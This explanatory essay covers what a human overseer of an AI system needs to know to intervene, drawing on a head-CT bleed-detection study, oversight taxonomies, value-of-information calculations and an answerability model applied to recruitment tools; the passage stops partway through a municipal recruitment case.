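# What a human in the loop needs to know to intervene in an AI system, and why that information is often missing

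## Who the human in the loop is and what an intervention depends on

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in running an automated system and can check, correct or stop what it does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's labels and corrections are used to train a model further. Hospitals, employers and universities now use AI systems on the condition that somebody fills this role, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. A person who cannot tell a wrong output from a right one can make little use of the power to intervene.

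### A flag on a head CT

A radiologist on an emergency shift reads CT scans of the head, and an AI tool reads them too. Where the tool detects bleeding inside the skull, it flags the scan and lays a coloured heatmap over the suspicious area. On one scan it flags a bleed and she sees none. Overruling it is easy, since she only has to report the scan as clear. Doing so responsibly takes more, and Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, give an idea of how much. They ran a commercial tool, Aidoc, in the background on 2,153 emergency scans at Geneva University Hospitals over three months and compared its results with the final reports of senior radiologists. She would need to know:

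- How often a flag is right on patients like hers. In Geneva 73% of the flags were correct. Studies of the same product at other hospitals put the figure anywhere from 65% to 81%.
- What the tool takes for blood. Of its 101 false alarms, 35 were thickened stretches of the dura, the membrane around the brain. Others were dense masses, image artefacts, calcium deposits and ordinary blood vessels.
- What it overlooks, because she also has to decide when to distrust a clean result. The tool found 84% of all bleeds and 98% of those where several types of bleeding occurred together, but only two of eight chronic subdural haematomas, which are older collections of blood beneath the dura.
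- Whether this particular scan is one the tool handles badly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list patient movement, earlier surgery and a change of scanner or protocol among the likely causes of trouble.
- What follows from either mistake. A false bleed that stands can lead doctors to withhold clot-dissolving drugs from a stroke patient. A real one that she dismisses can delay surgery.
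- How her own eye compares. The junior radiologists in Geneva found 96% of the bleeds, well above the tool. Yet they missed 12, and the tool had flagged six of those.

None of the Geneva radiologists saw the tool's output while reading, so these figures describe only one software version of the tool and give no evidence of how well people overrule it. A list of one product's weaknesses may also mislead people who use another. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025) attributes 35% of 46 false alarms from a different bleeding detector to calcium deposits, which caused only a tenth of the false alarms in Geneva.

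Nobody has all of this knowledge. The developer, the organisation that builds the system (the AI Act says "provider"), knows which scans the model was trained on and how it performed in testing. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, is here the hospital. It could work out how often the system's flags are right for its own patients, but only if somebody compares the flags with the final reports. That takes radiologists' time, and *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) notes that most such checks cover small samples. The radiologist is the overseer, the person assigned to watch the system in use and intervene when needed. She has the image, the patient's history and her training.

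An intervention is any act that changes what the system does or what follows from it, such as correcting, overriding, pausing, stopping, or escalating to someone else. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses the word only for temporary changes after which the system resumes, but his ranking of interventions by mental effort is useful. In one of his examples, an AI system warns a plant operator that a pump is about to fail. If she has a spare pump, she can ignore the warning and wait to see whether the prediction comes true. She can also raise the pressure threshold that triggers the warning, and might then check past cases to see whether the warnings that proved correct would still have appeared. Changing the threshold requires much more knowledge of the system than ignoring one alert.

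### Approving, monitoring and supervising

People use "human in the loop" for jobs that differ in what the person can still prevent. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) criticise computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists for applying the term interchangeably to all of them. Their taxonomy, summarised in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), classifies these jobs by cause and effect. Strictly speaking, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without her. A person is on the loop if the process runs without her but she can prevent, modify or override its output. The correction may also come late, when someone reviews the system's work only periodically. *What UI Design Can Do* predicts that this delayed form will spread because it lets people oversee more systems, and more autonomous ones.

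The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis, because the hospital issues no report without one. For triage, which is the tool's commercial purpose, she is only on the loop, because the tool can move flagged scans up her reading list by itself and all she can do is notice a bad ordering and change it. A safety officer who reviews months of flags and final reports provides what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. This review can reveal patterns that no single scan shows, such as a jump in false alarms after a software update or worse results in one group of patients, and it can lead the hospital to restrict the tool. But it comes too late for patients the hospital has already treated.

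Even "on the loop" has no settled meaning. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on people and AI in military operations, uses it for situations in which nobody expects the person to step in before an error occurs. A hospital that buys a product with a human "on the loop" therefore learns little from the phrase about whether anyone can still avert harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares indiscriminate use of the loop metaphor to greenwashing, because it implies safety while obscuring what the person does. "Overseer" is a safer word because it implies less about what the person can do.

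### Four conditions, and why knowledge is the exposed one

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button may provide it, but a broken one does not, nor does a procedure in which the organisation ignores what the overseer enters. Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues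 give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour. He could have power, knowledge and self-control and still fail to reduce the risk, or even increase it.

In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, though each comes in degrees. Together, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also their conditions for moral responsibility. A radiologist who had no way of knowing that a flag was wrong is therefore not morally responsible for letting it stand, whatever her job description says. But Gaube and colleagues warn that blame for failures can shift from designers and organisations to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat.

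Epistemic access deserves separate study because a hospital cannot give a radiologist knowledge that the hospital itself lacks. It can grant causal power by setting a permission in its software, and it can do much for self-control and intentions through shifts, staffing and incentives. But much of what the radiologist needs to know starts with the developer and has to pass through several other people before it reaches her. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen helping and hindering factors, including system design, training and time pressure. Fourteen of them affect epistemic access, and five affect causal power. The list is illustrative, so the count proves little by itself, but it suggests that many things can go wrong with knowledge even when the override button works perfectly.

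### From a cue to an intervention

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, intervenes if necessary, and then monitors the system again to see what has changed. The radiologist, for example, compares the heatmap with the image, judges that the flag is wrong and that leaving it would endanger the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. If she has seen the same error several times that week, she can also report it to the safety officer, who goes through the same steps over a longer period.

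On this view, monitoring is a search for cues, which are observable signs that bear on whether the system is going wrong, such as an odd input, a low confidence score or a failed check. In the framework, monitoring can succeed only if a cue is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly.

An intervention depends partly on what information is available. The radiologist has the CT image and usually the patient's history, but may not know how uncertain the tool's result is. In Geneva, the tool reported only yes or no, with a heatmap for the positives. To estimate the uncertainty from outside, Fang and colleagues trained five models to detect bleeding, ran them alongside an FDA-cleared commercial product, and counted how many agreed with it on each scan. Full agreement was a reason for more confidence in the product's result, while little or no agreement meant that the radiologist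 should read the scan without relying on the product.

Across 2,919 scans, all five models agreed with a correct result in 51% of cases. They also all agreed with a wrong result in 138 cases, nearly a quarter of the product's 592 errors. Fang and colleagues present these cases as a small share, 4%, of all the scans. Most of them showed either extremely faint bleeding or structures that closely resemble blood, and these are presumably the scans where a radiologist would most like a warning. The extra cue also takes up attention. For clean results in a population where 5% of patients had a bleed, it improved accuracy by only 0.41% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

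*Detection.* An overseer can miss a cue that is on the screen. Nineteen of the bleeds that the Geneva tool missed were fresh subdural ones only 2 to 5 millimetres thick, mostly along the folds of the dura. A radiologist with interruptions and a queue of other scans may miss such a bleed too, and a clean result from the tool gives her no reason to look twice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where people faced this problem in another setting. Four groups of three domain experts had 20 minutes to find the grading mistakes in 82 student answers marked by an OpenAI model, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants went through the answers one by one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to search where the AI was likely to be weak, but that required some insight into its strengths and weaknesses.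 A workshop of twelve people is weak evidence, but the complaint is plausible, because an overseer who does not know where to look has to redo the whole job.

An intervention also depends on whether the person can interpret the tool's output. Blood and calcium both look bright on a CT scan. One patient in Geneva had calcium deposits on both sides of the brain, and the tool marked the right-hand one as a bleed. Pedrini and colleagues think a radiologist would rarely mistake such an image for a bleed. Someone with less training in reading scans might see the bright spot under the heatmap and think it confirmed the tool's finding. Confidence scores also need interpreting, since a poorly calibrated tool can give a wrong answer a high score.

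Monitoring should produce what researchers who study pilots and other operators have long called situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. The radiologist perceives the bright spot, understands that it is calcium, and foresees that the stroke team may hold back treatment if the flag stands. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley of 47 studies from several fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. Projection is easy to leave out of a display, but without it the radiologist could be right about the spot and still fail to see that the correction is urgent.

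Even with all of this in place, the overseer may still go along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when the evidence contradicts it. The AI Act mentions this bias by name, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds surprising. Sterz and colleagues point out that attending to other work is rational when a system is nearly always right, so the bias need not come from laziness, and that the habit grows the longer nothing goes wrong.

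A wrong suggestion from an AI can make people much less accurate, even when they have the evidence to check it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The readers had the mammogram in front of them every time, but many still followed the wrong suggestion. These figures do not transfer directly to a hospital, because the experimenters simulated the AI and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high.

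More information therefore doesn't guarantee a better intervention. Sterz and colleagues ask for "sufficient" rather than perfect knowledge, and deliberately leave open how much that is because it varies by context. The radiologist has a few minutes, a flag she doubts and some of the facts on the list. Two questions remain: how much of the list she needs before she can responsibly overrule the tool, and where the rest of it was lost between the developer's test results and her screen.

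## Measuring whether the information is enough for the decision

How much of the list the radiologist needs depends on how it would change what she does. Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as how much it improves the best possible decision, on average. A fact about the tool that could never change whether she overrules a flag has no value for that decision.

### What a cue is worth

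Suppose, for example, that 5% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and that each wrong output the overseer lets through causes a loss of 100. She can intervene on any output. Intervening always prevents the harm but causes a loss of 10, mostly in time. If an output has probability *p* of being wrong, letting it pass causes an average loss of 100*p*, compared with 10 for intervening, so she should intervene when *p* is above 10%.

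If she knows nothing about individual outputs, she can only assume that each has a 5% chance of being wrong. That is below the 10% threshold for intervening, so her best policy is never to use her override, even though it works. Letting every output pass has an expected loss of 5 per output, compared with 10 for intervening every time.

With perfect information, she would intervene only on the 5% of outputs that are wrong, and her expected loss would be 0.5 per output. Perfect information is therefore worth 4.5 per output, and no warning, explanation or training course can be worth more than that to her in this decision.

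Suppose she now has a cue that appears on 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 950 are right, so she sees the cue on 40 wrong outputs and 95 right ones. About 30% of the outputs with the cue are wrong, so she should intervene on them. Her 135 interventions cost 1,350 at 10 each, and the 10 errors without the cue cost 1,000 at 100 each. The total is 2.35 per output, compared with 5 without the cue, so the cue is worth 2.65 per output.

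A weaker cue appears on 30% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. Seeing it raises the chance of an error from 5% to 7.3%, which is still below 10%. She should therefore let the output pass with or without the cue, so its value is zero. If she intervened every time she saw it, her expected loss would rise to 5.55. A supplier could truthfully advertise that this warning is more common on wrong outputs, even though it wouldn't improve her decisions.

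| What the overseer has | Chance of error when she sees the cue | Best policy | Expected loss per output | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | – | Let everything pass | 5.00 | 0 |
| Weak cue | 7.3% | Let everything pass | 5.00 | 0 |
| Good cue, noticed half the time | 29.6% | Intervene when she notices it | 3.675 | 1.325 |
| Good cue, always noticed | 29.6% | Intervene when it appears | 2.35 | 2.65 |
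| Perfect information | 100% | Intervene on wrong outputs only | 0.50 | 4.50 |

The third row shows how much value is lost when a cue is available but the overseer sometimes misses it. If she notices the good cue only half the time, and her lapses are unrelated to whether the output is wrong, the cue's value halves. A hospital that bought the cue but crowded her screen enough to cause those lapses would lose 1.325 of that value per output.

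### When to stop looking

An overseer has enough information when what she could still learn is worth less than the cost of learning it. This stopping rule follows from an upper bound in Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), although Howard did not state the rule explicitly. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The most a decision-maker should pay the clairvoyant is also the most she should pay for any real study of that quantity, since a real study can at best remove the same uncertainty.

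Under this rule, how much information the overseer needs depends on the case. Suppose the overseer with the good cue can ask a colleague for a second opinion that settles whether an output is wrong. When she sees the cue, she would otherwise intervene at a cost of 10, and the colleague would spare her that cost about 70% of the time, so the opinion is worth about 7. Without the cue, the chance of an error is only 1.2% and the opinion is worth about 1. If a second opinion costs 5, she should ask for one only when she sees the cue.

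Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work would cost or how low its rivals would bid. He assumed that the cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Knowing the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much to the company as knowing the cost, although the bid's range was only twice as wide. This is because the rival bid determines whether a given offer wins. For an overseer too, what she is most uncertain about may not be the most useful thing for her to learn.

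Howard also found that knowing both quantities was worth 29/96, more than the 28/96 obtained by adding their separate values. Cues can also be worth more together. Suppose the overseer has two weak cues of the kind described above, which occur independently among wrong outputs and among right ones. When both appear, the chance of an error is 10.6%, just enough to justify an intervention. The pair is worth only 0.025 per output, but each cue alone is worth nothing. Removing every fact that is useless by itself may therefore remove some that are useful together.

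*The Value of Sequential Information* points out that when a decision-maker can buy information in steps, the first piece helps with both the original decision and the choice of whether to buy more. That makes it worth more than it would be if no further information were available. An overseer who asks only whether the next fact would change her mind may therefore stop gathering information too early.

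All these values are averages, so good information can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. In a 1967 sequel, Howard calculated a 7/32 probability that the bidding company would end up worse off by learning its own cost. The overseer with the good cue intervenes needlessly on 95 of every 1,000 outputs. Looking at just one of those 95 could mislead a manager into thinking the overseer should have ignored the cue.

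### Comparing sources when the costs are unknown

The stakes differ between hospitals and between patients, so it would help to know when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) examined such a ranking, which he credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One source is more informative than another if its user can do at least as well with it whatever the stakes. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, which is whether someone could produce the less informative signal from the more informative one by adding randomness.

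The weak cue is worse than the good one by this test. If a system shows a warning in about 33% of the cases where the good cue is present and about 19% of those where it is absent, the warning will appear on 30% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, just as the weak cue does. The weak cue is therefore equivalent to the good cue with noise added, so nobody could have a reason to prefer it.

Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possible states, such as right and wrong, sources can be compared by two kinds of error. Here these are missing a wrong output and flagging a right one. For example, a rare cue that appears on 50% of wrong outputs and only 1% of right ones misses more errors than the good cue but gives far fewer false alarms. When an intervention costs 10, the rare cue is worth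 2.155, less than the good cue's 2.65. When an intervention costs 40, the overseer should act only if the chance of an error is above 40%. The good cue never raises the chance that high, so it is worth nothing, while the rare cue is still worth 1.12. Which cue is more useful to her therefore depends on the cost of intervening.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence from cues until she has enough to warrant an intervention. Signal detection theory separates her sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before she intervenes. People tend to confuse the two when they call an overseer careful. Sensitivity here also differs from the medical term, which means the share of sick patients that a test finds.

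A manager who tells overseers to be more vigilant may only lower their criterion for intervening. They will then catch more errors but also stop more correct outputs, without getting better at telling the two apart. To raise that sensitivity, the manager has to give them better cues or teach them to read the existing ones.

The best criterion for intervening follows from the error rate and the costs. A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears on wrong outputs than on right ones. This is 80/10, or 8, for the good cue and 30/20, or 1.5, for the weak one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an error after seeing a cue are the earlier odds times this ratio. Before the overseer sees a cue, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19. The overseer should intervene when the probability of an error passes 10%, which means odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed (1/9)/(1/19),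 or about 2.1. Only the good cue meets this criterion.

As a system makes fewer errors, a cue must be stronger to justify intervening. If the developer improves the model until only 1% of outputs are wrong, the starting odds of an error fall to 1/99 and a cue needs a likelihood ratio above 11. The good cue, with a ratio of 8, no longer justifies an intervention. An overseer who now ignores a warning she would have acted on last year may be reasoning correctly, even though her behaviour looks like automation bias. Telling the two apart requires knowing the error rate and the consequences of intervening and not intervening, as well as how often she accepts the system's output.

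### Information that the overseer has not used

So far the overseer has known only the error rate. Real overseers know other things too, so the practical question is what a further signal would add to that knowledge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure this from records of past decisions.

They start with R(V), the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees a signal V. She knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. R(∅) is her expected payoff without a signal. The information value of V is R(V) − R(∅). For the good cue, with losses written as negative payoffs, this is −2.35 − (−5) = 2.65, as before.

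Next they treat the decisions a person has already made, D, as a signal too. The added value of V over those decisions is R(D and V) − R(D). Any information she uses must eventually show up as variation in her decisions, so if V adds nothing to D, either V is irrelevant or she already uses it. For the overseer who notices the good cue half the time, R(D) is −3.675 and the added value of the cue is 1.325, which is the half of its value she misses.

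To estimate the added value, an analyst trains one model to predict the true outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal together. The analyst then finds the best action under each prediction for every past case and averages the difference in payoff. R(D) measures how well an ideal reader could do using the person's decisions, not how good those decisions are. An overseer who intervenes at every weak cue has a loss of 5.55, but an ideal reader of her decisions would let everything pass and lose 5. This helps distinguish an overseer who lacks information from one who has it and acts on it badly.

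Guo and colleagues tested the measure in a preregistered online experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI prediction. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had rescaled values, so that people would find them hard to interpret. The experiment varied, among other things, which AI model made the predictions. One model used all six features, with some noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four features that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%, but the six-feature model could add much more information to people's own estimates.

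The other half concerned explanations. One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second also saw an explanation from SHAP, a standard method that shows how far each feature pushed the prediction up or down. A third saw the SHAP explanation with highlights from a new method, ILIV-SHAP, which marked the features that gave the model information people's estimates usually lacked. The table gives the reduction in people's average error, in percentage points.

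| Model | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

For the six-feature model, the highlights beat both plain SHAP (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010), which supports the idea that an explanation should point to what the person is missing. The evidence that the measure can help choose between models is much weaker. Guo and colleagues write that the model with more complementary information led to larger improvements, but the overall improvements were 6.24 and 5.96 points, with p = 0.555 in their own test. Without highlights, that model helped slightly less than the other. With the four-feature model, gains were smaller with the highlights than with either alternative. Perhaps people gave more weight to highlighted advice even when it had little to add, but the experiment can't confirm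 this.

The test conditions were also favorable, and Guo and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. They created the gap in people's knowledge themselves by disguising two features, so they knew in advance where the AI could help. In an older dataset with 1,088 participants and four tasks, they found that people generally improved more with the AI's advice on tasks where the AI had more to add. There was one exception. The AI had more to add in a task with census data than in one about cities, but people improved less than half as much on the census task.

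Their two other analyses use records from more realistic tasks. In the first, they compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with five image models trained to detect heart dysfunction, using blood tests as the ground truth. Every model captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the reports had left unused. The reports also added information beyond what each model provided, which could be a reason for a hospital to use both. The 20% probably overstates what the radiologists missed, however, because a rule-based program had reduced each report to positive, negative or uncertain and discarded everything else the radiologist wrote.

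The second analysis uses data from a deepfake experiment that Groh and colleagues published in 2022. In it, 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake, saw the prediction of a detector that was about 65% accurate, and could then change their answers. The detector's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value (the match with its accuracy is a coincidence). People's first answers contained about 15%, and their revised answers contained about 30%, even though everyone had seen the detector's prediction. The detector is old, and its accuracy is no guide to that of current ones. The more important result is that people's final answers lacked more than half of the information value that the predictions offered. Guo and colleagues also found that people would have gained more than the detector from attending to flickering faces, specific advice that a training session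 could include.

### When the person and the AI have read the same evidence

If a radiologist and an automated bleeding detector both detect a bleed on the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same misleading patch of calcium may have led both to the same error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically.

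In their notation, v(H) is the value of what the human knows, and v(A, H) is the value of the human's and the AI's information together. The marginal value of the AI is v(A, H) − v(H), which can be far smaller or far larger than the AI's value on its own. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one positive result and 83.1% after two, if the two results rest on independent evidence. A doctor who needs to be fairly sure before she treats would gain almost nothing from either result alone but a great deal from both together. If the AI merely summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read, its marginal value for that expert is close to zero.

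An ideal decision-maker would account for the overlap between the AI's advice and what they already know, and could never lose by seeing the AI's output. Amin and colleagues assume instead that people treat the two as independent, an error psychologists call correlation neglect. The benefit of the AI then equals its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly, and is negative when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

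The size of the penalty depends on the overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI's advice helps. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently precise one improves them.

Suppose the person estimates some quantity, and her own evidence is exactly as precise as what she knew beforehand. Her expected squared error is then 0.5 in the model's units. Now suppose she gets advice from an AI that is half as precise as she is and takes two thirds of its cues from evidence she already has. An ideal user would reduce the error to about 0.483. If she ignores the overlap, her error is about 0.507, which is worse than with no advice. If the AI is instead as precise as she is and the overlap stays the same, her error falls to about 0.481, even though she still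 double counts the shared evidence.

The model implies that if people keep neglecting the overlap as the AI becomes more precise, the AI alone will eventually do better than the person with the AI. This would never happen with an ideal user. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI systems should be trained to predict what people miss, and that better training or interfaces could keep the human contribution useful for longer.

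These theorems describe a stylised person, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. For the radiologist, the overlap is probably high but not complete, since the Geneva tool flagged six of the twelve bleeds that the junior radiologists missed. Even so, the model implies that she needs to know how often flags are right on scans where she sees nothing, as well as how often they are right overall.

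### Where the numbers come from

The calculation requires an error rate and a number for how bad each outcome is, and the overseer may have neither. The error rate of one product can differ between hospitals, as the studies of the bleeding detector showed. The numbers for harm are even harder to get, because somebody has to decide how bad a missed bleed is compared with a delayed treatment. If the harm from a wrong output is set at 1,000 instead of 100, the overseer in the example should intervene on every output, including those without a cue, and the good cue becomes worthless because it can no longer change what she does. Her duties may also raise questions other than whether to intervene, such as what to tell the patient, and the calculation leaves those out.

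Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients, and they use Blackwell's ordering to compare sources of information without fixing those weights. This only requires testing a simple family of payoff functions, each with a different probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. In the running example, this means moving the 10% threshold through its whole range. Among the five X-ray models, VisionTransformer was more informative than the rest at every threshold, and Inception v3 was less informative. A hospital could therefore rank these two without agreeing on how to weigh the errors. But the ranking would not show whether the best of the five was good enough, because the stopping rule compares a value with a cost. Where two sources have no Blackwell order, like the good cue and the rare one, the hospital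 would still have to agree on the weights to rank them.

The paper proves that the estimate of added value can fall short of the best achievable figure by at most twice the range of payoffs times the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. This bound is small for a well-calibrated model, but it can be loose. In the example, payoffs range from −100 to 0, so a calibration error of one percentage point allows a shortfall of up to 2 per output, when the good cue is worth only 2.65 in total. The bound also applies only to the cases in the records, so it does not cover next year's patients if they are different.

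Another objection is that nobody interprets evidence as the ideal decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues reply that R(V) is only a benchmark, and that the gap between it and actual performance shows how much room there is for improvement. This is a fair defence of R(V) as a tool for analysis, but it makes the measure less useful for judging whether a particular overseer has enough information. Amin and colleagues argue that ideal use would require complete knowledge of the AI's reliability, the person's own reliability and how the two are related, and that people rarely come close to this.

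A safety officer with months of flags and final reports can get around part of this problem by estimating the likelihood ratios and giving the radiologist a short instruction about which warnings to act on and which to ignore. The radiologist then needs to know much less, but she has to trust figures she cannot check during a shift.

Failures that nobody has imagined are a more serious difficulty. An analyst can value a cue only against a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, so a cue that would reveal a failure missing from the list has a calculated value of zero. In the example, outputs without the good cue are wrong only 1.2% of the time, so the overseer should not spend 10 on any of them. Suppose a software update then introduces a new kind of error that never triggers the cue. She will keep passing those outputs, and the records will look as good as before because nobody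 is checking the outputs that contain the new errors. Neither the Blackwell test nor the calibration bound would reveal the problem.

Gathering information in stages helps somewhat. Checking a few randomly chosen outputs catches errors and also shows whether more checks are needed. Calculating the value of that second benefit requires estimating the probability that the error rate has changed. Gaube and colleagues recommend making cues available, including signs that the system is working under conditions unlike those of its training. A radiologist who hears that the hospital has replaced its scanner has a reason to check more of the tool's clean results, even if she cannot yet say what might be wrong with them.

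## Information as answers to the questions of a particular role

A radiologist who has decided whether to overrule a flag must still sign the report, and she may later have to explain to a patient, a colleague or the safety officer how she reached her conclusion. The safety officer, for example, may suspect that early flags sway people's readings and want to know whether the flag appeared before or after she first looked at the scan. The answer cannot change what she should write about this patient, so it has no value for her decision. But the safety officer needs it to do his job, and he can get it only if somebody has kept a record.

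Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue in *Transparency as Answerability* that people have enough information when they can answer the legitimate questions of their role, meaning those that arise from its rights, obligations and practical responsibilities. A question is answerable for a role if the system preserves the information needed to settle it and people in that role can access that information. The "system" here is the whole decision process, including the people and meetings in it. Because questions and access differ by role, the same process may be transparent to a manager but opaque to an applicant.

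### Sites, channels and alternatives

The model maps information using sites and channels. A *site* is anything that holds information, such as a CV, a score or a shortlist. A *channel* is a step that turns the information at one or more sites into new information at another. A recruiter scoring a CV and a language model scoring an answer are both channels. Channels run in one direction, from the first inputs to the final outcome, with no loops. An analyst who needs more detail can replace a channel with several smaller ones, so "AI assessment" might become a filter, an interview and a scoring step.

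Inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic, treats a question as a set of alternative answers and defines it by the information that would resolve it. Someone who asks whether a machine or a person scored a candidate has two alternatives in mind. A log entry naming the human evaluator would resolve the question, even though it contains more than the person asked for.

Questions also presuppose things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* notes that asking whether there was a quorum at a meeting presupposes that the meeting took place. If it did not, the best reply is to say so. In the model, a question is ill-posed for a system that does not match what the question presupposes.

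For *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025), a study of a recruitment company, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang interviewed two recruiters and a developer about a tool that ranked candidates against a job description. The recruiters did not know that the tool discarded their description whenever the client had supplied one. In those cases, a recruiter who asked how her wording had affected the ranking would be asking about an effect that did not exist. An overseer in this position has to learn something about the system before she can ask the right question. Three interviews cannot show how common such misunderstandings are.

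If the presupposition holds, the system settles the question fully when it is compatible with exactly one alternative, and partly when it rules out at least one alternative but leaves several. For example, the tool in the 2026 paper interviews job candidates by chat and scores their answers. The map fully settles whether the tool uses the CV for scoring, because the developer deliberately excluded CVs. It only partly settles how the tool produces a score, leaving four possibilities: fixed rules, automated analysis of free text, automated assessment of competence, or a human evaluator. Finding out what happened to a particular candidate requires a *trace*, a record of the information at every site during one run of the process.

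### What a role can reach

A trace may exist but not be visible to the person who needs it. Brännström and colleagues therefore describe a role by its questions and by two kinds of access: what the person knows about how the process works, from documentation or training, and what she can see of actual cases, through screens and logs. They compare the first to a manual in a drawer and the second to a wall of live gauges. She needs the manual to interpret the gauges, but the manual doesn't show the current pressure.

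Suppose an overseer can see six sub-scores that seem to make up a candidate's total, but another step that she knows nothing about can also affect the total. Under the model, she cannot conclude that the six sub-scores produced the total. She knows only that the candidate's answers led to a total and that six sub-scores appeared along the way. The sub-scores are probably a good guide to the total, but to explain a rejection she needs to know what caused it, and the hidden step could have overridden everything she can see.

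A system is transparent to a role only if people in that role can answer all of its questions with the access they have. This standard is demanding because a single unanswerable question is enough to fail it, however unimportant the question is.

The standard is lenient in one respect, since Brännström and colleagues deliberately do not require that the person would understand the answer. Their main reason is that even a clear presentation cannot supply an answer the system has not kept. They also expect people to find answers about their own duties comparatively easy to understand, but this reason is less convincing. A recruiter may be able to open a full table of scores without knowing what a low score on one question means, and Brännström and colleagues acknowledge that such access does not make the system effectively transparent to her. Answerability is therefore better read as a minimum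 requirement for sufficient information, because an overseer who can reach the answer may still not understand it well enough to use it.

### A recruitment tool for a municipality

The 2026 paper applies the model to a commercial AI tool that a municipality was considering for its own recruitment. The municipality commissioned an assessment before connecting the tool to anything. Brännström and colleagues draw on more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and representatives of the developer, and on the municipality's policies and the developer's compliance documents. The modellers mapped both organisations' processes and checked the maps with the people involved. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment, though the firm was not paid for the academic analysis. The municipality and the developer were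 also keen to comply with the AI Act, so an assessor elsewhere might learn less.

For senior posts, the municipality's recruiters and hiring managers each scored the CVs on a four-grade scale and then met to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates took a personality test and had an interview, a recruiter checked their references, and the hiring manager made the final choice. Much of this was informal; for example, nobody formally recorded the grounds for the shortlist.

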